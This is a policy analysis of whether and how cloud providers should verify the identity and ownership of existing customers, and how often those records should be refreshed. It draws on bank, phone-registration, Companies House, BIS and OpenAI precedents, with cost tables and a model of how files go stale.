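The exercise took 27 months longer than planned. Two months before it ended, the head of compliance at FNB, one of the big banks, told the Mail & Guardian that about 95 percent of the bank's clients had been through the process and that freezing accounts had helped. FNB was assessing its own performance. If every bank had done as well, and the remaining clients had as many accounts as the average client, about 850,000 accounts would still have been unverified.

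The Mail & Guardian reported an estimated total cost of 750 million rand, without naming a source. That is about 44 rand for each of the 17 million bank accounts, but the estimate seems to cover the whole act, including new clients and institutions other than banks, so checking an existing bank account probably cost less. The estimate presumably excludes the time clients spent queuing with certified copies. FNB spent 35 million rand just on telling its clients what they had to do.

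Some of the cost was avoidable. Louis de Koker, a law professor quoted in the article, said that a client with a checking account and a mortgage often had to prove their identity twice because the bank's databases were not connected. Banks faced fines of 10 million rand or more, and he thought they had overreacted by asking for more than they needed. He said the process had given banks tidier records and a better understanding of their clients, but criminals could still produce false documents good enough to fool any bank employee.

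There is little evidence of how the checks affected crime. Critics noted that there had been only 39 fraud convictions since 2003, while the Financial Intelligence Centre's director said it would take five to eight years to judge the checks' effect. Convictions are also a poor measure because they don't count launderers whom the checks deterred.

### Phone companies disconnect the lines

South Africa extended identification requirements to mobile phone users in 2009, even though its experience with banks had shown that people with low incomes could have difficulty proving their identity, according to Cenfri's *Financial Integrity & Identity*. Pakistan and Nigeria went further and disconnected very large numbers of existing customers.

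Pakistan moved fastest. After the December 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, the government ordered phone companies to verify the owners of about 103 million SIM cards by fingerprint. Customers went to a shop, where a scanner checked their fingerprint against the national identity database. The campaign ran from January to May 2015, and the companies blocked more than 25 million lines, about a quarter of the total.

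Nigeria started with an even shorter deadline. In December 2020 the government gave phone companies two weeks to block every line that was not linked to a National Identity Number, at a time when most Nigerians did not have one. It then extended the deadline repeatedly. In April 2022 the companies barred outgoing calls on more than 70 million lines. In August 2024, the month before the final deadline, the regulator reported that owners had linked 153 million lines, or 96 percent.

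The identity database explains most of the difference between the two countries. Pakistan already had fingerprints for most adults, so a check took minutes, while Nigeria had to enrol tens of millions of people before they could comply. No comparable database covers cloud customers, who may live in any country, and fingerprints cannot show who owns a company.

The number of blocked lines is also easy to misread. Many people in both countries had several SIM cards, and letting a spare one lapse did not mean they were hiding anything. A review of existing cloud accounts would similarly close many old test accounts and abandoned projects, so the number of closures would be a poor measure of how many dangerous customers the provider had found.

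In 2015 Nigeria's telecoms regulator fined MTN, the country's largest operator, 1.04 trillion naira (about $5 billion) for failing to disconnect 5.2 million improperly registered lines. It later reduced the fine to 330 billion naira. Fines this large give phone companies a strong incentive to disconnect customers when in doubt.

### Companies House spreads the work over a year

The most recent large example is the UK company register, which had 5.48 million companies in March 2026. Companies House, the agency that runs it, long had no power to check what people filed, and the register listed directors under the names "Jesus Christ" and "Darth Vader", according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026). Since 18 November 2025, directors and "persons with significant control" have had to verify their identity. Persons with significant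 control are broadly those who own more than a quarter of a company or control it in some other way.

New directors must verify their identity with Companies House before they take up the post. Existing directors had to do so during a transition year, each by the date of their company's next confirmation statement, a yearly filing which confirms that the information on the register is up to date. Owners who are not directors had to verify in the first two weeks of their birth month, according to Geary (2026) in *Millions of directors still unverified*. These staggered deadlines divide the work into manageable portions without anyone having to rate the risk of the six to seven million people Companies House expected to verify, a figure reported in PQ Magazine's *Identity verification rollout*.

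Companies House also started early. More than a million people verified during a six-month voluntary period, which gave the agency a chance to fix problems before the checks became compulsory (Companies House, *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026*, 2026). By January 2026 the number had passed 2.5 million (Companies House, *Becoming the trusted guardian of corporate transparency*, 2026).

By the end of June, 55 percent of directors and 42 percent of persons with significant control had confirmed their identity, according to official figures cited by Geary. The figure for directors is less alarming than it looks, because only about 61 percent of companies would have reached their filing dates by then if those dates were spread evenly over the year. Geary, whose employer sells verification services, presents both figures as a warning.

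Many companies missed their date, though. Companies House sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026, according to figures that Spotlight on Corruption obtained. If due dates were spread evenly, around 2.9 million companies would have come due in that time, so up to a third of them may have been late, or fewer if some companies got more than one letter. Law Debenture, where Geary works, also reports in *Companies House and ECCTA* that only 55 percent of confirmation statements were arriving on time.

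Most of the latecomers seem to have complied in the end. On 11 November 2026, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement, and another 11.4 percent were on a route to compliance or enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*). If these percentages apply to the whole register, about 650,000 companies had not finished when the year was nearly over. Companies House aims for every company to have complied or be on one of those routes by March 2027, a target it could meet with many companies still unverified.

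The November figure is also a better measure of compliance among directors than among owners, because it counts requirements tied to the confirmation statement, and owners who are not directors have a separate deadline. Spotlight on Corruption found that 183,000 controlling shareholders were in default in May 2026. For a cloud regulator worried about hidden ownership, it would be more useful to know how many of those shareholders are still in default than how many directors have complied.

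The checks have had modest results so far. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports over 75,000 corrections to personal data, roughly one for every 160 verified appointments, and 14,000 inaccurate addresses for persons with significant control. Neither number includes people who gave up a false identity because they could not verify it, and that may be the larger benefit.

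Enforcement has been gentle. Companies House begins with a default letter and may pause enforcement if the person explains the delay, according to its *Companies House approach to non-compliance with mandatory identity verification*. The first three directors the Insolvency Service prosecuted for not verifying on time were fined £80, £166 and £307, plus costs, in September 2026. One had verified around nine months late, shortly before appearing in court, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). Fines this small would hardly deter someone using a company to launder money.

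The scheme has gaps where a cloud regulator would most want information. Spotlight on Corruption points out that the government has set no date for checking companies that act as directors, or the officers of companies that are controlling shareholders. If a corporate group buys a British start-up, the start-up's directors still have to verify their identities, but the group's officers do not. The government has also postponed checks on the people who file documents. In January 2026 Companies House said these would start in November 2026 at the earliest, and by August the date had moved to November 2027, according to Learnsignal's *Companies House Identity Verification* (2026).

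### How well the precedents fit cloud accounts

| Precedent | Treatment of existing customers | Result | Fit with cloud accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rule, 2003 | Exempt if the bank reasonably believes it knows them | No count of unchecked customers | Weak for companies, whose owners change |
| FinCEN ownership rule, 2018 | Exempt unless monitoring suggests a change | No count of unchecked customers | Weak unless providers also monitor ownership |
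| FATF Recommendation 10 | Checked by materiality and risk | Depends on the country | Good for setting priorities, but providers know little about risk |
| FATCA, from 2014 | Checked by account size; small accounts exempt | Banks could ignore most small accounts | Strong for large accelerator customers |
| South Africa, 2003–2006 | Everyone, largest and riskiest first | About 95 percent at one bank by July 2006 | Strong on order, weak on checks in person |
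| Pakistan, 2015 | Everyone, by fingerprint | About a quarter of lines blocked | Weak; no shared identity database |
| Nigeria, 2020–2024 | Everyone, by national identity number | 96 percent of lines linked after almost four years | Weak as a method, useful as a warning about deadlines |
| Companies House, 2025–2026 | Everyone, on dates spread over a year | 88.1 percent of companies by November 2026 | Strong for remote checks, weak for corporate owners |

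Small accounts slowed the schemes that covered every customer, and a large cloud provider has a great many small accounts. South Africa allowed almost two years longer for low-risk clients than for the largest ones. FATCA avoids this problem by excluding small accounts, but a cloud rule that did the same would need to link each customer's accounts, much as FATCA does, or a customer could rent 800 GPUs through a hundred accounts of 8 each. Linking is harder when the accounts share no tax number and each has a separate email address and card.

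Cloud customers can be anywhere, and few ever meet anyone from the provider. South African banks could ask clients to come to a branch, and Pakistani phone companies had shops with fingerprint readers. Companies House is more like a cloud provider because most people verify through an app. Those who can't, including many directors abroad, can use an authorized firm, and Geary says that such firms can verify people in more than 120 countries. That is encouraging for checks on individuals, but finding out remotely who owns a foreign company is harder, and the British figures provide little evidence about it.

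The size-based precedents are more useful for accelerator customers than for cloud customers in general, because frontier training needs so many chips. A provider that began with its largest accelerator customers, as South African banks began with their largest clients, would soon have checked the customers who use most of the computing that matters for AI oversight and much of what matters for export control. This order would do little about hackers, who need only a few ordinary servers. South Africa's timetable would probably have left such a small account until September 2006, and FATCA's size bands would have exempted it from review.

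## Should identification duties reach cloud accounts opened before a rule took effect?

A rule that covers only new cloud accounts would miss many of the customers that matter most for export control and AI oversight. A company that rents thousands of accelerators has probably had an account with some provider for years, and it can add hardware to that account without opening another. The number of exempt accounts would fall slowly as customers left. If 15 percent of exempt accounts closed each year, 44 percent would still be open after five years. Large customers have more data and software to move, so they presumably leave less often. At 5 percent a year, 77 percent of their accounts would still be open after five years.

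Out-of-date customer records were also part of the reason for a rule. The International Center for Law & Economics quotes a 2021 Commerce Department notice explaining that foreign hackers are especially hard to trace when US providers "do not maintain updated information and records of their customers". Exempting accounts opened before the rule took effect would leave the oldest of those records as they are.

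### Early opening and resale

Exempting existing accounts gives people a reason to open accounts before the rule takes effect. On the timetable BIS planned, anyone who followed the news could have had a year or more to do so, and opening an account usually costs little or nothing. A regulator could reduce the problem by setting the cut-off at the day it publishes the proposal, though accounts already open by then would remain exempt.

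Exempt accounts would be worth something to people who can't pass a check. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, warns that the foreign customers the government most wants to find will lie and cheat, for example by hiding behind shell companies or buying verified accounts on the black market. An exempt account would be even more convenient for them, because the provider has no passport on file that might fail to match the buyer. Its price would depend roughly on how hard the check is to get past, so stricter rules for new customers would make old accounts more valuable. A foreign company can also get an old account legally by buying the business that has it, as Fernhill's new owner did.

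ITIF's warning can also be used to argue against checking old accounts, since criminals who can buy verified accounts will keep doing so. But the check would still help investigators, because the provider would have a record of whoever passed it and perhaps sold the account. For an exempt account, they might find only an email address.

### Objections from industry and civil-liberties groups

The comments on the 2024 draft mostly address whether cloud providers should identify customers at all. Some of the objections are stronger for existing customers, and others are weaker.

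BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, argued that providers would have to check all their customers to find the foreign ones. It said this would mean reading documents in many languages and searching for owners, however small or safe the customer. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, also argued that the emergency-powers law behind the draft does not let the government regulate purely American transactions. Existing accounts make it harder to identify foreign customers, because the provider has to go through its whole customer list instead of asking each new customer at sign-up.

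A provider could avoid much of the sorting by checking every account that uses many accelerators, including those of American companies. This would also catch companies like Fernhill, which is still American on paper. But it would make CCIA's legal objection harder to answer, because the rule would openly require checks on American customers. A new law from Congress would probably be a safer basis for such a rule than emergency powers.

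Customers could also object that a new rule would change their existing contracts. A company that committed to three years of cloud spending, for example, did not agree to hand over its owners' names. But the change would affect only service the provider has not yet delivered, and governments often change the rules for businesses with contracts in progress. The November 2026 remote-access rule does this to data centers that were already serving Chinese companies.

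Existing accounts sold through resellers are harder to cover. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses such as web hosts and cloud providers, wrote that resellers guard their customer lists closely. The company that owns the servers may never have had the customer's contact or payment details, and its existing contract with the reseller may give it no right to ask for them. A rule could put the duty on the reseller and allow time to amend these contracts.

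The coalition also said that providers rarely, if ever, ask who a customer's beneficial owners are, and that fully complying with the duty to keep this information up to date would probably be "practically impossible". That is a good argument against asking every corporate customer, but a weaker one against asking the few thousand largest, which often negotiate their contracts and have an account manager who can ask them.

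On privacy, CCIA argued that collecting so much personal data would conflict with the EU principle of data minimization, under which companies should collect no more than they need. It also feared that foreign governments would demand the data, or copy the rule to target dissidents and journalists. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warns that others could obtain and compromise the data. Existing customers can also object that they signed up when their provider asked for less. Limiting the checks to large accelerator customers would spare nearly all individuals except those customers' owners.

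BSA also worried that customers would move to foreign providers with no such checks. This seems less likely for existing customers than for new ones, because an existing customer may need months to move its systems. Large accelerator customers that moved would also face the due diligence that many overseas data centers have applied since November 2026.

### Whether checks on small accounts would catch anyone

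CCIA (2024) and ten other associations wrote in a joint letter that hackers are unlikely to give their real details. They cited the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the president, which concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. The associations' members would pay for the checks, but the Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, reached a similar view. In its *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024), Steve Kelly wrote that hackers could recruit Americans to sign up for them, and that sophisticated state hackers would find the checks only an inconvenience.

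This is a strong objection to checking every small old account. Hackers need only a few servers, so their accounts tend to be small, and they are the customers most able to fool the check. Renting 10,000 accelerators with a stolen passport is much harder, because they cost $18 million a month at the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed for Fernhill, and the provider will want a signed contract and proof that the customer can pay.

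The institute and the associations preferred an alternative in the BIS draft, under which a provider could be exempted from the identification duty if it ran an approved program to detect and stop abuse, for example by watching for suspicious activity and suspending the accounts involved. Such a program covers old and new accounts equally because it monitors customers' activity. However, it would not show that a foreign group had bought Fernhill, since the new owner might use the GPUs in an ordinary way.

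Dormant accounts still pose a risk because owners who no longer use them might sell them. The provider could leave a dormant account alone until somebody logs in, then require identification before that person can rent anything. Accounts that stay dormant would need no checks.

### What it would cost to check existing accounts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that its whole proposal would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. It assumed that each provider opens 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that need identity checks, and that an operations manager would spend about 20 minutes on each at $118 an hour, or $39 per account. BIS applied the upper limit of 1,000 to every provider, even though it wrote that four large companies dominate the market.

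None of the nine cost tables in the draft counts existing accounts. Two give totals, and the other seven cover checking new accounts, reading the rule, writing an identification program, updating it, certifying it, training foreign resellers and processing reports. The table on annual certification comes closest, because it includes the inventory of foreign customers' unverified accounts. BIS allowed 8 to 24 hours of a manager's time and five hours of a lawyer's for the certification. If a provider had 10,000 unverified accounts, even 24 hours would give the manager less than nine seconds for each.

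Providers do not generally publish how many accounts belong to foreign customers, so suppose for illustration that a large provider has a million existing ones. Checking each once, at $39 per account, would cost $39 million, a thousand times what BIS allowed for a provider with 1,000 new accounts. It would take 330,000 hours, or a year's work for about 165 people. If the provider instead spent ten hours on each of the largest 1 percent, which might be enough to trace the owners through several companies, it would pay $11.8 million and need about 50 people for a year.

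The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought $39 was far too low. It cited a 2022 survey by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, that found banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each KYC review. The two estimates probably describe different work. Twenty minutes might be enough to compare a passport with a face and a payment card, whereas a bank that spends $4,500 is presumably investigating a large company. A ten-hour review at the same hourly rate would cost $1,180, within the banks' range. At the banks' prices, reviewing the 10,000 largest accounts would cost between $5 million and $45 million.

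Most banks in the same survey did 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, and nearly all had between 500 and 3,000 people working on KYC. At 4,000 reviews a month, a provider could review its 10,000 largest accounts in two and a half months, but a million accounts would take almost 21 years.

The total depends heavily on how many customers count as large and how many of the other accounts software can clear. In the table below, each large accelerator customer gets a ten-hour review. The last column is based on software clearing 90 percent of the other accounts at $1 each and a person spending 20 minutes on each of the remaining 10 percent.

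| Share of the million accounts that count as large accelerator customers | Review only these | Also check everyone else by hand | Also check everyone else, 90 percent by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $1.2 million | $40 million | $6 million |
| 1 percent | $11.8 million | $50 million | $17 million |
| 5 percent | $59 million | $96 million | $64 million |

Software cuts the cost of checking everyone by about 85 percent if one account in a thousand is large, but by only about a third if one in twenty is, because most of the money then goes on the ten-hour reviews. Once 3.3 percent of accounts get such a review, the reviews cost as much as a 20-minute check of all million accounts. The threshold should therefore depend on how many accelerators a customer rents, since a rule that included every student who rents one GPU for an afternoon could be very expensive.

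The estimated savings from software are probably too high, because the accounts it can't clear will be the difficult ones. If a person needs two hours for each of these instead of 20 minutes, the average cost of checking a small account rises from $4.80 to $24.50.

These figures leave out customers' time, the support staff who answer their questions, the revenue lost when customers leave, and the cost of setting up an identification program. A member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that setting one up would cost a smaller company more than $1 million and take at least a year of engineering. But a provider that has to identify new customers needs most of that system anyway, so including old accounts adds little to the setup cost.

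Checks on large accounts are cheap compared with what the customers spend. A ten-hour review of Fernhill would cost less than 0.1 percent of its bill for June 2026. For a customer who spends $5 a month, a $39 check costs almost eight months of revenue, and the provider might prefer to close the account. CCIA warned that compliance costs would also force providers to withdraw many free services, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic.

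### Five designs compared

| Design | When a large existing customer faces a check | Cost for the million accounts | Resale value of old accounts | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | Never | None | High and lasting | None |
| Everyone by a deadline | By the deadline | $39 million for basic checks | Mostly gone after the deadline | High, because everyone has to respond at once |
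| Phasing by risk or size | First | $11.8 million for the top 1 percent; $50 million if the provider goes on to everyone else | Small accounts keep theirs until their turn | Low at first, higher when small accounts come due |
| Check at the next event | When it renews, changes owner or asks for more computing | Spread over years; depends on how many customers have an event | Low for buyers who need more computing, high for others | Low |
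| Inventory with closing dates | By the date the provider sets | The cost of finding the foreign accounts, plus the checks | Lasts until the closing date | Depends on the dates |

A permanent exemption is hard to justify for large accelerator customers, because reviewing them costs little compared with what they pay. A single deadline for everyone is also hard to justify, because most of the work would go into small accounts, where the checks are least likely to help. Small accounts also caused most of the delays when banks and phone companies tried to identify all their customers.

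Phasing by size would also meet less resistance from industry. BSA wrote that KYC could play an important role in AI oversight if the government aimed it at the most capable models, and it suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations for reporting foreign customers. That threshold is far too high for export control, since a customer of Fernhill's size would need many years to reach it. Still, BSA's position shows that at least part of the industry objects more to the breadth of the 2024 draft than to checking large customers. Phasing by risk is harder, because providers know much less about a customer's risk than about its size.

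The inventory comes from the BIS draft. For each foreign customer it had not verified, the provider would tell Commerce when the account began, how and when it planned to verify the customer, and when it would close the account if it could not. It would also explain how it planned to stop people who failed verification from opening new accounts. BIS set no limit on how late the closing date could be, so a provider could have chosen one several years away.

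An inventory could also conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which bars providers from giving the government information about a customer without legal process. The Global Network Initiative raised this concern about BIS's proposed reports on AI training, and an inventory that details individual accounts might have the same problem. Reporting only totals would probably avoid it, but officials could not then follow up on particular accounts.

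A check at the next event has a practical advantage over the other designs. Customers will answer questions to get an account. A year later they already have the account, and the provider can do little except send reminders or threaten to cut them off. When a customer wants something new, the provider can again withhold it until the customer answers.

### OpenAI's checks on existing customers

OpenAI requires existing customers to verify their identity before they can use some of its newer models. In April 2025 it introduced a "Verified Organization" status for developers who use its models in their own software. Singh, in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, reported that the aim was to reduce unsafe use of AI. Developers did not have to pass the check to keep using the models they already had.

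By November 2026, OpenAI could require verification for certain products, features and programs as well as models, according to its *API Organization Verification*. It may verify a business, an individual or both. Businesses provide their legal name, address and official documents, and individuals photograph a government ID and sometimes themselves. Passing the check for one product does not necessarily give access to another, so a customer may face several checks over the years. Customers who fail keep their existing access.

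Some legitimate customers with old accounts have had trouble with verification. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer whose business account was older than ChatGPT reported using their ID to verify a personal account. The business account then failed verification, and they could not get the newest models for it. Another thread, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, complained at launch that each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a customer whose check had failed learned that they could not retry but that the organization could keep using existing models. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often checks fail.

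A failed check did not shut down software that was already running, so OpenAI could use a strict and partly automated check without resolving every mistake immediately. A cloud provider could check requests for more accelerators or a newer type of chip in the same way. Fernhill, for example, would have kept its 8 GPUs while the provider decided whether to let it have 800.

But the same feature leaves a large gap. OpenAI often releases models that developers want, so many developers will eventually ask for something that requires verification. A cloud customer with 10,000 accelerators on a three-year contract may not ask for anything until the contract ends, and a foreign buyer could take over the company in the meantime. OpenAI's list of required information also omits a company's owners. If a cloud provider used the same list, Fernhill could pass verification after its sale with its real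 name and genuine documents.

### Combining the designs

A fixed deadline for reviewing the largest accelerator customers would close most of that gap. Providers could have six months or a year, and the reviews would cost the provider with a million accounts about $12 million. Providers would check other customers when those customers renew a contract, ask for accelerators above a set limit or return to a dormant account. The government could require providers to count the large accounts they had not yet verified and set a final date for closing those accounts.

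Small active accounts that never change would remain unchecked, and hackers would end up with some of them. Checking them all would cost the same provider up to $39 million more. Because hackers can easily get past an identity check, the provider would probably stop more of them by spending that money on detecting abuse.

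## How often should customer information be refreshed?

Checking every existing account once would keep a provider's files accurate only for a while. The 2024 BIS proposal let each provider decide how often to check again. Banks have long had to choose such intervals, and theirs range from one to ten years.

### How a bank refreshes a file

The bank starts by rating the customer's risk. The *Final Notice* (2025) that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator formerly called the FSA, issued when it fined Barclays describes one such system. Barclays scored its corporate customers every month on product, geography, industry and type of entity, and used the scores to rate them as low, standard or high risk.

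A customer's risk rating determines when the next review is due and how thorough it has to be. Barclays' policy was to review high-risk customers every year.

As the due date approaches, the bank asks the customer whether its details are still correct. The Reserve Bank of India's *Updation/ Periodic Updation of KYC* (2025), a draft circular, called for at least three notices before the due date and three reminders after it, including a letter in each set. Customers whose details have not changed can declare this by email, at a cash machine or in the bank's app.

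The bank then compares the answers with its file and the account's activity. In a 2016 refresh, Barclays' staff wanted to know who controlled the customer, what its business was, and whether the payments matched the turnover the customer had predicted. If the owners have changed, the bank verifies the new ones. It then rates the customer again, and the rating determines the date of the next review.

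A refresh does not have to repeat the original identity check. The FCA notes that UK firms need not re-verify a customer if they verified them properly the first time and have no reason to doubt the evidence. The European Banking Federation (EBF) has asked for the same flexibility in the EU. In Fernhill's case, the provider mainly needs to find out whether the founder still owns the company, even if the passport on file has expired.

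A cloud provider could follow the same steps, though it would have little besides its usage records to base the first rating on.

### Timetables in the EU, India and the United States

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will set maximum intervals for updating customer information in the EU from 10 July 2027. Article 26, reproduced by Springlex (2024), requires banks to update information at least every year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for all others. A bank must also review a customer's information sooner if the customer's circumstances change or the bank learns a relevant fact about the customer.

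The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, writes the detailed standards. It published the final version of its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) on 30 September, for the European Commission to adopt. An earlier draft from February let banks apply lighter requirements to low-risk customers' data if nothing relevant had changed, no event called for an update and the account showed no suspicious activity. Springlex's *Article 23 Customer identification data updates in low-risk situations* shows that the five-year limit still applied in those cases.

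Banks do not have to bring every existing file up to the new standard by July 2027. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, AMLA confirmed this at a public hearing during the consultation and said that banks should update high-risk customers' files first and the rest "within the applicable timeframe". If the five years run from July 2027, the last files would be due in July 2032. If they run from each customer's last update, some files would already be overdue in July 2027. The final standards may have settled this differently, since Mittelstand Cafe's *AMLA-RTS zur Kundensorgfalt* (2026) reports that they change how much leeway banks have with existing customers.

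India's intervals are much longer. Banks there update high-risk customers every two years, medium-risk customers every eight and low-risk customers every ten, according to Telangana Today (2026). Even so, in its circular, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) described a "large pendency" of overdue updates, including on accounts that receive welfare payments, and complaints from customers who found the process difficult. It gave low-risk individuals until 30 June 2026 or a year past their due date, whichever was later, and told banks to let them keep using their accounts in the meantime. Longer intervals reduce the number of reviews due each year, but customers can still ignore the reviews.

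The United States does not require banks to update customer information on a fixed schedule, as FinCEN told them in 2020. In February 2026, FinCEN also removed one of the few events that automatically required an update. Until then, a bank had to identify a company's beneficial owners every time the company opened another account. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) lets the bank do this only when the company opens its first account, when the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on the information it has, and when the bank's own risk procedures require it.

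FinCEN argued in 2016 that the opening of a new account was a convenient time to ask customers who owned them. Banks replied that large companies open many accounts, sometimes several in a day, and that asking each time was expensive and achieved nothing. The same objection would apply to a cloud rule that required an ownership check for every new account or project, because some customers create them constantly. The rule could avoid this by requiring the check only if the customer had not confirmed its owners in the past year.

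When a bank's risk procedures call for an ownership update, the customer can confirm, even verbally, that the information on file is still correct, as long as the bank records the confirmation and knows of nothing that casts doubt on the information. This is quick and probably works well for honest customers.

### Updates prompted by events

Compliance software vendors promote "perpetual KYC", in which a system monitors company registers, news and account activity and updates a customer's file when something changes. *The End of the Onboarding Snapshot* (Díaz Santos, 2026), published by the software vendor ThetaRay, presents FinCEN's proposed changes to its due-diligence rule and AMLA's standards as moves toward continuous checks.

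Supervisors want banks to review customer information in response to events, but European supervisors still expect scheduled reviews too. Regulation Tomorrow reports that AMLA's draft guidelines of June 2026 cover both periodic and event-driven reviews. Sweden's supervisor, Finansinspektionen, expects firms to keep assessing whether their customer information is sufficient and current, and to check whether customers' transactions fit it. The FCA describes event-driven reviews as falling outside the set schedule and lets each firm decide which events should prompt one. An EU bank would still have to meet the one-year and five-year limits, however good its alerts were.

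US rules come closest to requiring a refresh only in response to events, since a bank that notices nothing relevant during its normal monitoring can leave the customer's file as it is.

The main argument for keeping some timetable is that when a bank misses a due date, the customer appears on a list of overdue reviews, which a supervisor can ask to see. Nobody may know if the bank misses an event that should have prompted a review. Cloud providers would probably miss more of these events than banks do.

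### Nationwide's timetable existed only on paper

In December 2025 the FCA fined Nationwide, a British building society with about 18 million customers, £44,078,500 for weak money-laundering controls between October 2016 and July 2021. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) shows that Nationwide had a sensible timetable for reviewing customers. From October 2018 its policy required a review every two years for high-risk customers, every three for standard-risk and every five for low-risk. In November 2019 it lengthened the standard-risk interval to five years.

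Nationwide had a process for these reviews only for customers it already rated as high risk. In mid-2020 that was about 2,000 customers, or one in 9,000, which its own consultants called "exceptionally low". When Nationwide later improved its risk ratings, it found more than 18,000 other customers who might be high risk.

The number of reviews required may help explain the gap. Reviewing 18 million customers every five years means 3.6 million reviews a year, or more than 14,000 every working day. A cloud provider with a million accounts would need to do about 800 a day.

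In July 2019 Nationwide began collecting fuller information, but only from new customers and from existing customers who wanted another product. That came to 888,618 people in the year to March 2020, about 5 percent of its customers. At that rate it would have taken 20 years to reach everybody, even if no customer was counted twice. Nationwide later decided that about 830,000 existing customers needed fuller checks as a priority. A rule that had cloud providers refresh information only when customers made new requests could be just as slow.

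One Nationwide customer received 24 fraudulent payments from the government's pandemic furlough scheme, worth £1.35 million over 13 months and then £26.01 million in eight days. Nationwide's software produced alerts once a month, and staff had up to 20 working days to investigate each one. The tax authority found the fraud first, and the FCA says about £800,000 is still missing. The FCA believes Nationwide should have reviewed the unusual activity from at least late 2019. But even a yearly refresh could easily have missed those eight days, so the fraud is better evidence for fast monitoring than for frequent refreshes.

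### Barclays reviewed the right customer and learned little

The FCA fined Barclays £39,314,700 in July 2025 over its handling of a single corporate customer, the gold company Stunt & Co. (The FCA also announced a £3.1 million fine for a separate Barclays case, which concerned checks at sign-up.)

Stunt & Co opened an account with Barclays in January 2015 and predicted a turnover of £3 million. Barclays rated it low risk. Between July 2015 and August 2016, the company received £46.8 million from Fowler Oldfield, a jewellery business whose directors were later convicted of money laundering. The FCA considers this money the proceeds of crime. Stunt & Co's owner was acquitted in March 2025, on the basis that he neither knew nor suspected that the money came from crime.

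Unfavorable press reports led Barclays to start an unscheduled review in January 2016, about when a yearly review would have been due. At least £20 million had arrived from Fowler Oldfield by the end of that month, and up to £27 million more came in during the review. Barclays asked for evidence of the owner's wealth and of Fowler Oldfield's own money-laundering checks. The material it received included a tax form that classified Fowler Oldfield's trade as mainly food, drink or tobacco, and Barclays did not query this.

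Police raided both companies in September 2016. Barclays nevertheless completed its review in January 2017 with questions unanswered, and kept the low rating. Because of that rating, it did no periodic review in 2018 or 2019, even though a court froze the accounts in August 2018. By then, its own policy listed court orders as a reason to consider a review and allowed 90 days to complete one.

A shorter review interval would have done little in the case of Stunt & Co, since Barclays began a review at roughly the right time but failed to get answers. A regulator that counted completed reviews would have recorded this one as a success. The company's rating also delayed the next review, which might have corrected it. Scoring the company every month didn't help because the score relied on wrong information. Barclays had classified it as a jewellery retailer, although the company had said it refined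 and traded gold.

A cloud provider could avoid part of this problem by basing its ratings on the number of accelerators a customer rents, which it knows from its own billing records.

### How the interval affects the number of stale files

Suppose that a fact in the file, such as who owns the customer, changes at random at an average rate of λ times a year. The chance that the file is still correct *t* years after a check is e^(−λt). If the provider checks every *T* years, the time since the last check is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T*. Averaging over that period gives the share of files that are stale at any moment:

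stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, this is close to λT/2, because a change goes unnoticed for half an interval on average.

The table applies the formula to intervals that banks use, and to a quarterly check for comparison. The costs are for a provider that has 10,000 large accelerator customers and spends ten hours, or $1,180, on each review.

| Interval | Who uses it | Stale files if 5 percent change owner a year | Stale files if 20 percent do | Yearly cost |
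|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None of these banking rules | 0.6% | 2.5% | $47.2 million |
| 1 year | EU limit for higher-risk customers | 2.5% | 9.4% | $11.8 million |
| 2 years | India, high risk | 4.8% | 17.6% | $5.9 million |
| 5 years | EU limit for everyone else | 11.5% | 36.8% | $2.4 million |
| 8 years | India, medium risk | 17.6% | 50.1% | $1.5 million |
| 10 years | India, low risk | 21.3% | 56.8% | $1.2 million |

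The 5 and 20 percent rates are illustrations, since there is no good public figure for how often cloud customers change owners. The relevant rate is higher if the provider wants every detail to be right. If a customer's owner, directors and address change independently at rates of 5, 10 and 10 percent a year, something in the file changes at a rate of 25 percent a year.

Shorter intervals quickly become poor value. At the 5 percent rate, moving from five-yearly to yearly reviews costs another $9.4 million a year and leaves about 900 fewer stale files at any time, which is roughly $10,400 a year per file avoided. Moving from yearly to quarterly reviews costs another $35.4 million a year and leaves only 184 fewer, or about $193,000 a year per file avoided.

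Whether $10,400 is worth paying depends on the harm a stale file does. If a review costs *c* and leaving a stale file uncorrected for a year does *h* dollars of harm, each account costs about c/T + hλT/2 a year. The total is lowest when

T = √(2c / (hλ))

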